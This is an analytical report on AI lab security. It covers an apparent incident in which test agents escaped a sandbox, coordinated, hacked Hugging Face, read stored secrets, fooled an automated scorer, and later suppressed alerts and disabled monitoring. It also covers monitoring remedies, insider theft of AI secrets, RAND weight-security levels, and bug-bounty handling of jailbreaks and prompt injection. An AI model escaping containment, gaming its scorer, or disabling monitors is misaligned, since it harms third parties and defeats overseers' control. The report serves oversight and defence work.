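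Security staff would recognise many of the faults, such as credentials shared between agents in different experiments, a service inside the sandbox that could reach the internet, and patchy monitoring. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, reduces the lesson to whether an organisation can spot an AI inside its network and shut it down fast.

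By 27 June, OpenAI had found the agents and knew which test they came from. Staff on call considered stopping the test but decided not to. The repair on 5 and 6 July was respectable by normal standards, since responders isolated the server, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and informed the maker. It failed because OpenAI then let the intruders back in by restarting tests with the same research model, which it had trained while the message board was open. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

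The third reading, poor coordination, best fits the period between the first observation and the restart. One group had seen agents on the internet, another had seen them scanning the network and exchanging notes, and a third had found that someone had taken over a server. Together these observations pointed to agents that cooperated, escaped and seized control of systems, but each group seems to have judged only its own part. OpenAI came close to accepting this when it wrote that such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its safety and security staff had also reportedly worked under different executives since March.

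The events of 27 June don't fit this reading well. The responders that day could see without anyone else's information that the agents were breaking the rules of the test, and they still let it run. That was a mistake of judgement, and a better system for passing on warnings might have helped only by bringing in someone more worried than they were. There is also no evidence that the leaders would have kept the tests closed on 7 July if they had known about May. Stopping a test delays research, and before the Hugging Face attack few people had seen a reason to accept the delay.

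Even so, the coordination failure matters most for how a company divides its safety work. Better-aligned models would have been less likely to attack, and a tighter sandbox would have delayed them, but both take months or years to build and neither will ever be perfect. One meeting on 6 July between the people who had seen the agents in May and the people who had just rebuilt the server could have kept the tests closed.

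### Joint paging and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main remedy is to alert the teams together, before anyone has decided what kind of incident it is. Monitors check agents' reasoning and actions and notify security and research staff of anything worrying, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

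The rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. Under the new rule, a test should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, and the responders on 27 June had shown that it was real. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

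It is less clear whether the rule would have applied. OpenAI describes joint paging as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but all three alerts that its staff received between 27 June and 19 July came from security and infrastructure monitoring. Network scans are routine events for a security tool, so it might rank one too low to page anyone in research.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been on about 9 July, nearly two weeks after responders had read the June alert and let the test continue. An earlier page helps only if the people who receive it are willing to stop the work. OpenAI's claim may also overstate the improvement, because the company improved its monitors by studying this incident.

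### A protocol for misalignment

The second remedy is a misalignment response protocol, which OpenAI is adding to the AI safety plan, one of its two incident plans. It has four parts:

- Triggers, graded by severity, would tell staff when to escalate. They include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on other companies' security. OpenAI wants them to cover security signals as well as model behaviour, which could close the gap left by the paging rule.
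- A set procedure would cover how staff assess and pass on a warning, whether it comes from a monitor or an employee.
- A list would name the teams that must join each response.
- Decision rights would settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

The right to approve a restart may be the most useful of these. In July OpenAI stopped the agents for a day or two, and the damage followed from restarting them. Companies usually think more about who can order a stop. On 6 July, the obvious question for an alignment specialist with a say in restarts would have been what had changed about the model.

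In August OpenAI described most of the protocol in the future tense. It has not published the finished text, so outsiders don't know which powers each job has. Putting the protocol in the safety plan also risks delaying its use, since a security responder who sees a stolen password may consult the cybersecurity plan first.

### The August pause

OpenAI also slowed its research. It used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, disclosed in August, to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, and it moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company delayed the release of Astra.

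OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the break-in and Astra's abilities. Altman gave a franker reason to the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz. He said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". This suggests that OpenAI's leadership saw the break-in as more than a security problem, even though much of the work during the pause was on security.

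### How the remedies have worked since

The most informative public test came on 20 September, when an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within minutes, a large improvement on July, when OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company. Decisions are still slow, though. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by two hours.

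A more serious weakness appeared in October. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI had found agents in use inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A paging rule fails if an agent can block the page. The following month, OpenAI found in its research that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

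The total number of incidents is in dispute. According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The figures don't show whether the remedies are working, because many of the cases may date from before August, and more reports could mean that staff had become better at noticing and reporting problems.

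### California's lawsuit

State officials began investigating within weeks. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August. The inquiry concerns a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His first main claim is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public with promises of strict control over its experiments. His second is that the company's conduct was a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also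 accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

The state wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, the number of people misled. The court orders are probably the greater threat, since they could give a judge influence over how OpenAI tests its models.

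The warnings in May and June are central to the case, because the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI ignored a sign if the on-call staff understood the danger and carried on, and missed one if its leaders never heard about the message board. The lawsuit may force the company to disclose who knew what, a question that METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask.

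The complaint also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's security tool issued an alert about agents inside the company's own network on 19 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding the keys. But Hugging Face's records were needed to confirm that the two companies were investigating the same intruder.

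OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case had barely begun by then, and no court had ruled on the claims.

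Pusateri has a point about the other laboratories. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the incident prompted these similar admissions. Anthropic faced the same argument over causes when it first blamed a misconfiguration.

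Three developers with different structures had the same kind of accident, so OpenAI's division of labour can't be the whole cause. All three were testing powerful models before release, and hacking tests in particular reward an agent for getting past barriers. OpenAI's case stands out for its scale and for the three warnings its staff received before the break-in. It is not clear from those reports whether Anthropic or Meta had similar warnings.

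## Theft by insiders and the protection of model weights

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying the company's plans for AI supercomputers to a personal account, and Google took about nineteen months to find out. His case is probably the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer. Ding had a company laptop and permission to read the documents he took, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers in July 2026.

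### How Google missed the theft

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres. According to The Wire China, he first spoke to the chairman of a Chinese start-up in May 2022, and on 21 May he uploaded 129 files to his personal Google account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, totalling over 14,000 pages, and was running his own start-up in China.

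Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google's detection software relied on clues such as a document's author and original folder, which the copying removed. Google also logged six million uploads and downloads a day, more than anyone could read. Ding's 129 files were about one event in 46,000. They would have stood out much more if someone had compared his laptop's activity that day with its usual activity.

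In early December 2023, Google's security staff saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about other employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, denied having another job. He signed an affidavit that he had deleted any confidential files from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He therefore downloaded them after signing the affidavit.

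Google already had evidence that Ding was lying. He had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it to make him appear to be at the office, while his laptop's network address placed him in China, but nobody compared the two records. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reports that within three days of his resignation, Google learned from outside the company that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

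Google cut off Ding's network access an hour after the tip but left his laptop usable. The next morning he came in with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files before Google locked the laptop. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That is harsh about the early uploads, which Ding had disguised, but fair about how Google handled the case in December. Fuller had a named suspect by then, and when investigators later examined the laptop's logs, they found the rest of the uploads within days.

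### What the thieves took

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

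On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

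The Justice Department's list of the stolen secrets covers the design of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card, but not model weights. These secrets could help a rival build the machines to train many models, whereas stolen weights would give it one finished model. Prosecutors said the documents would let someone skip large parts of a design process that took Google more than ten years, but a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of the system from them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone.

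The AI company xAI made similar accusations in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking confidential files about its Grok chatbot. It sued OpenAI the following month. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) says the suit against OpenAI originally alleged that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. The reported allegations don't include the theft of weights.

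Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. According to Konduparty (2026), OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

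Theft is often hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of job. Lin pointed out that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. When the chairman of the first Chinese start-up asked Ding about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that an employee's knowledge was not, once he had left. Security teams cannot protect much of what a competitor wants, because employees carry it in their heads.

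### RAND's five security levels

Weights are easier to protect than designs and research ideas, because the files are very large and few people need a copy. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

Some invented numbers show why this helps. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If only one megabyte a second can leave the system, a thief needs about 23 days to copy the model. Under the same limit, Ding's 14,000 pages, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 23 minutes, so it would hardly have delayed him.

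Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published the standard guide to the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. They list 38 ways to attack a developer and define five security levels, each by the strongest attackers it should probably stop. They also give rough examples of the resources those attackers might have.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Example of their resources |
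|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, perhaps with access to the company already |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
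| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND names insiders at level 3, but they are also a threat at higher levels. Its list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired, all of which a state can do better than a criminal gang. A company that has reached level 3 may therefore be able to stop an employee acting alone for money, but not one helped by an intelligence agency. RAND thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

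Much of RAND's advice is about limiting access. It recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can access the weights, and strengthen the software through which staff use a model. It also recommends an insider-threat programme. These measures need not stop research, because an engineer can usually run experiments on a model without being able to download it.

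### Which level developers meet

Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 names a RAND level that the company meets. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting. OpenAI says it protects its unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. A company with these controls could be at level 2 or level 4, depending on how well they work.

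Google DeepMind recommends security levels that follow RAND's scale, but these recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels. The company's "level 2+" also covers insiders, whom RAND does not mention until level 3.

These companies have a reason to be vague, since describing their weaknesses precisely would help thieves. An outside auditor could confirm a company's security level without publishing the details. Until one does, customers and governments can't tell whether the company's defenses would stop a criminal gang, let alone a state.

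### Which insiders count

Anthropic has changed how its safety framework treats theft by insiders. The October 2024 version described a security standard, called ASL-3, for models that could seriously help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard was meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and "internal employees". It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, including by compromising an insider.

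In May 2025, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request more access to them. The new version also explicitly excluded insiders whom a state had compromised, but it still covered other employees. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its current standard still excludes some insiders.

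Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the 2025 change for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. He had a good point, because the excluded employees are those who could most easily steal the weights. An Anthropic engineer with a job like Ding's might well be among them, since Ding worked on the software that trains and runs models.

Protection against a skilled administrator is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic said publicly that it wasn't claiming to provide it. A broad promise that the company couldn't keep would have been worse. But "most attackers" is a generous phrase for a standard that leaves out the people with the closest access to the weights.

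### Why insider risk falls between teams

A security team can see that a file has left the company, but it usually can't tell why. The employee's manager may know that the person is unhappy or often abroad. The personnel department handles the interview, and lawyers decide whether the company has a case. The security staff treated Ding's theft as a possible personnel problem, got a signature, and ended the inquiry on the basis of his false denial.

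Insider theft is harder to guard against because researchers often need to read work from other teams. At the trial, Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents he took, and that nobody seemed to understand the company's labels for confidential material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyers had reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to show that the documents were not really secret. Still, when so many people are allowed to read a document, opening it is not suspicious, so investigators have to look at what someone does next.

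The security team can't decide on its own how to protect model weights from insiders. Cutting access slows research. If access stays broad, the team needs managers and personnel staff to share what they know about individual employees, and most employees would object to much of that.

### A warning and a leak at OpenAI

Safety researchers also complicate insider programmes, because their job can require them to criticise the company and consult people outside it. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that he had allegedly leaked information.

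Aschenbrenner gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He said colleagues and some of the company's leaders called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so.

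The alleged leak concerned a different document, in which Aschenbrenner said he had written down ideas about future safety and security measures. He said he checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a passage about when it expected to build artificial general intelligence. According to Aschenbrenner, the company also told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning.

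In July 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. OpenAI also disputed his description of its security. The Times was reporting on a hacker who broke into the company's internal messages in early 2023 and copied discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI said it had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. In his account the incident came after his memo, so the two sides may be describing different events.

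Aschenbrenner sent the memo to directors, who are supposed to hear about serious risks, so he was escalating a concern. He shared the other document outside the company, which an employer can reasonably restrict even if the author means well. The dispute is over whether OpenAI punished him only for sharing that document or also held the memo against him. If he remembers the conversation correctly, the company treated his warning to the board as a reason to punish the leak more severely. OpenAI has not published records that would settle the question.

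Security staff can confuse a theft with a researcher's request for advice because their software would record much the same event in both cases, an internal document sent to someone outside the company. Investigators at Google mistook a real theft for a lesser offence, and Aschenbrenner says that executives at OpenAI treated a routine consultation as a serious offence.

Clear rules would help with both mistakes. A company can tell researchers in advance which drafts they may send out and who must check them. It can also promise not to discipline anyone for taking a concern to the board. If that person is then accused of a leak, the company can have someone other than the executives they criticised investigate. Some whistleblower laws also protect staff, but employees need to know whom to tell before they have to rely on those laws.

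### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work for which human insiders need access, and OpenAI's internal models have broad access to its systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat AI as a potential insider threat. Anthropic plans to monitor "insiders (both human and AI)", and Google DeepMind has a plan for rogue agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring.

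Security staff already know several methods that work on agents. The simplest is to give each agent only the access its task requires. This may be easier with agents than with people, because a company can issue a password that expires when the task ends, and an agent has no career reason to read other teams' work. But an agent that has to stop and ask for every file saves its user little time, so employees will be tempted to give it all their own permissions.

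Two-person approval can also work when some approvers are AI models, provided that the approvers are different enough. Suppose that each approver would let through one harmful request in a thousand. Two people deciding independently would both approve about one in a million. Two copies of the same model might share a blind spot, which could leave the chance near one in a thousand, so at least one approver should be a person or a differently trained model. People can't carefully check hundreds of requests a day, so the company should reserve human review for a few actions, such as copying weights, changing permissions or turning off a monitor.

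Logs may be more informative for agents than for employees, because many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Google's records showed what Ding uploaded but not why. The logs have to be stored where the agents can't edit them, and somebody has to act on them. Google's system for recording activity on staff computers collected about three trillion data points a day, and Ding still got past it. Having AI search the records, as Anthropic plans, could make that volume manageable, but the choice of model then matters for the same reason it does with approvals.

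Vetting works much less well for models than for employees. An employer can check a person's references, criminal record and finances, and can hope that someone who has behaved well for twenty years will continue to do so. A new model has no such history. Developers can run it through thousands of tests, far more than a job applicant would accept, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Approving a badly flawed model is also more harmful than hiring one dishonest engineer, because the company may have thousands of copies of the model at work the same day.

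Deterrence is the hardest safeguard to replace for AI agents. Most employees have a salary, a reputation and a family to lose, and Ding's sentence may discourage others even though it was short. A company can shut an agent down or retrain the model, but it has little reason to expect either threat to keep an agent honest. Penalties can even make matters worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automated scorer to fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it.

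## Bug-report rules that separate safety from security

AI companies also learn about flaws from outsiders, and they pay for some of these reports through bug bounty programmes. A company that runs one has to write down which flaws it will pay for and which it will send elsewhere, so its rules are unusually direct evidence of where it draws the line between safety and security.

Most of the hard cases involve a jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules, or a prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. The victims usually differ, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text they asked for, while a prompt injection can make an agent harm the person it is working for.

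### Was a boundary crossed?

Security teams usually ask whether a flaw lets someone cross a boundary or see data they shouldn't. OpenAI (2025) applies this test in its policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. The policy covers flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI wants people to report through "dedicated channels". The software company Red Hat uses the same test and does not class AI safety issues as security vulnerabilities.

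Harmful text alone usually doesn't count as a security bug, because the user was entitled to send a prompt and get a reply, nobody else's data has leaked, and the system is still running. The reply also often adds little danger. In its first reward criteria for AI, Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

This is narrower than the textbook definition of a breach that Singhal uses, because bounty programmes mostly look at the consequences. Under the textbook definition, a jailbreak could count as a breach even if the model's text is harmless, because the model has arguably entered a state that its developer did not authorise.

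Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems defines prompt injection as producing unintended output with "a specific security impact". An injection that steals another user's data is rated Critical if the victim does nothing, and Important if the victim has to click something. Copying a confidential model by studying its replies is also Critical. Microsoft lists harmful content separately, as either in or out of scope for investigation, and gives it no severity rating.

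As a result, Microsoft has a rating for the theft of someone's emails but none for advice on biological weapons. Its scale measures damage to computer systems and data, so it has no obvious place for damage that happens in a laboratory months later. The company calls content issues "an emerging space", and the missing rating doesn't mean that it considers the advice less serious.

### What each programme accepts

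On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly concerns agents, and covers hijacking by prompt injection as well as harmful actions that involve no attacker, for which the reporter has to show plausible and material harm.

Some of OpenAI's other categories are harder to recognise as safety. It accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, which looks like an ordinary breach of confidentiality. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans, the trust and safety problem that arose in the Tumbler Ridge case.

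Google sorts reports into security, abuse and content. According to its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security loophole needs to be fixed, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature that needs protection against large-scale misuse. Google handled AI reports under its abuse programme until 2025, when it created a separate programme for them, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Under the new programme, Google pays for reports of security and abuse problems, but not for jailbreaks, prompt injections or "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

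Google's exclusion of prompt injection is partial. Google apparently won't pay someone just for getting a model to obey hidden text, but will pay if the model then does something harmful to the victim. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, in which an injected prompt summarises a victim's email and sends it to the attacker.

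Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code. Under its policy of 7 May 2026, people should send jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a separate email address. It also pays for some jailbreaks through invitation-only programmes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that offered rewards for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

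| Programme and date of terms | Accepts | Excludes or redirects | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty, November 2026 | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Model behaviour, which OpenAI sends to other channels | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw and $100,000 for an exceptional one; up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agent hijacking that works at least half the time; other harmful agent actions; ban evasion | Jailbreaks; unauthorised access goes to the security programme | Up to $7,500 |
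| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | People without an accepted application | $50,000; less for partial success |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's data, leak sensitive information or extract model parameters | Content issues go to reporting tools inside each product | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 by some accounts |
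| Microsoft severity classification, undated | Prompt injection with a security impact; model theft; extraction of private training data | Content issues get no severity rating; child abuse material goes to a separate form | Sets no rewards |
| Anthropic public bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and harmful content go to an email address; compromises involving insiders are out of scope | $100 for minor cases, such as a change to documentation; the policy text has no general scale |
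| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on weapons topics | Narrower jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 |

The figures for OpenAI's security programme come from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Quinn, who covered the safety programme's launch, gives its maximum payout as $7,500, when the security maximum was already $100,000. But OpenAI doesn't always pay less for safety reports, since a universal biology jailbreak earns more than an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to pay well when it has defined in advance both the harm it fears and what counts as proof.

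### Three sample reports

Suppose outsiders find three flaws in both OpenAI's and Google's products: a jailbreak that produces offensive text, a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological advice, and a weakness that lets a web page make an agent leak a user's file.

| Report | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | Both public bounties refuse it; it can go in as ordinary feedback | The AI programme refuses it; it goes in through the product's reporting tool |
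| Biological advice | Both public bounties normally refuse it; the Bio Bounty takes it only from an accepted applicant with a universal jailbreak | The AI programme refuses it; it goes in through the product's reporting tool |
| Leaked file | The safety bounty team takes it if it works at least half the time, and may pass it to the security team | The AI programme takes it as a leak of sensitive data |

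OpenAI specifically excludes reports of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language. Excluding them does little harm, because the company learns almost nothing from one rude reply. But the same logic would have excluded complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update, which crossed no security boundary and exposed no data. OpenAI considers flaws outside its list case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can fix them with discrete steps, but a chatbot's whole manner probably can't be fixed that way.

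The biological advice is the most worrying case. OpenAI (2026) runs its Bio Bounty privately, and members must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to defeat a preset biosafety challenge. A biologist who accidentally gets one dangerous answer while using ChatGPT for work has no universal jailbreak and isn't a member. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the security programme has no breach to investigate. The biologist could apply to join, ask for an exception or send feedback, but none of these guarantees that a specialist will read the report soon.

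Google's route is simpler but no better suited to an urgent case. The biologist would use the same reporting tool as someone complaining about bad language. Google doesn't state in its bounty terms which team reads such a report or how quickly. At Anthropic, the biologist could at least write to an address meant for safety problems.

The leaked file passes the usual test, since private data reached someone who shouldn't have it. At Google it could earn up to $15,000 in a flagship or standard product. At OpenAI the reward depends on which programme takes the report. The safety programme covers this attack by name, but the security programme pays up to four times as much for a critical flaw, which gives researchers a reason to describe the leak as unauthorised access. Google avoids this problem for the reports it accepts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with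 $30,000 Top Reward*, a single panel reviews both security and abuse reports and pays the highest reward available under either category.

At OpenAI, both the safety programme and the security team could reject even this report. If the web page works one time in five, it misses the safety programme's threshold, and the security team could reply that the agent used only permissions its user had given it. At that rate, the attacker would still collect about 200 files if 1,000 agents read the page.

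Anthropic's public policy is similarly unclear about prompt injection, which it doesn't mention. The policy covers code but excludes "model content and responses", and an agent that follows instructions on a web page and leaks a file involves both. Anthropic does accept reports of some flaws in its agents, such as ways around the prompt that asks Claude Code users to approve a command.

### Why companies keep the channels apart

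The best reason to separate safety reports from security reports is that they need different experts. Someone who can trace a stolen password may not know whether a biological protocol would work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, separates security effects such as stolen data from safety effects such as content that encourages self-harm. The red team takes its security categories from established catalogues of attacks and works out the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

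Safety issues and security bugs also need different repairs. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it asked people to report model safety issues on a separate form because these were not discrete bugs that staff could fix directly and often needed substantial research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. An engineer can fix a flaw in a login page in an afternoon, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many close variants that still work. It therefore makes sense not to pay a bounty for each variant, though what the variants have in common is still worth investigating.

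Reproducibility is another difficulty, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A reviewer who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once if it succeeds half the time (1 − 0.5⁵), but a 67% chance if it succeeds one time in five. OpenAI's 50% threshold therefore saves reviewers a lot of work. But software can run 20 tries, which would raise the chance for the weaker attack to about 99%. A fixed threshold also ignores severity, and a company should probably want to hear about a rare leak of medical records before a reliable leak of shopping lists.

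The volume of reports is a weaker reason to separate safety from security than it first seems, because floods of AI-generated reports have hit ordinary security programmes, and separation would not have prevented them. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its review queue. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) covers GitHub's decision to split its bounty into public and private schemes. Anthropic deals with the problem more directly by requiring a working demonstration and reserving the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

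Still, paying for every jailbreak would attract many reports, since anyone with a chatbot account can look for one. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks when it began testing payments that year. Axios wrote that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The separate channels have therefore brought some safety reports into the bounty system for the first time.

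### When no team takes the report

Critics of separate channels complain that a problem can fit no channel's definition. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to AI flaws themselves, which are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit a model's randomness and lie outside traditional threat models.

Accidents are especially likely to fall outside the rules. Microsoft's supplementary guide for sorting AI security reports covers only intentional, malicious behaviour, although the research behind it also dealt with accidental failures. An outsider may see an agent evade a restriction on its own, with no attacker involved. Google excludes alignment issues from its AI programme, so that person may have to use a product feedback tool to report behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's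 category for harmful agent actions is better suited to such reports.

There seems to be no documented case of a safety team and a security team at one of these companies each refusing a serious report as the other's job. The closest public example involves xAI's Grok chatbot. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a flaw that let attackers extract personal data from Grok still worked in August 2026, although xAI had known about it since June. SC Media reported no reply from xAI. The delay in fixing the flaw may have had nothing to do with which team received the report.

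The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because a report that nobody accepts rarely leaves a public record. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, so even many accepted reports about ChatGPT won't appear in the CVE catalogue.

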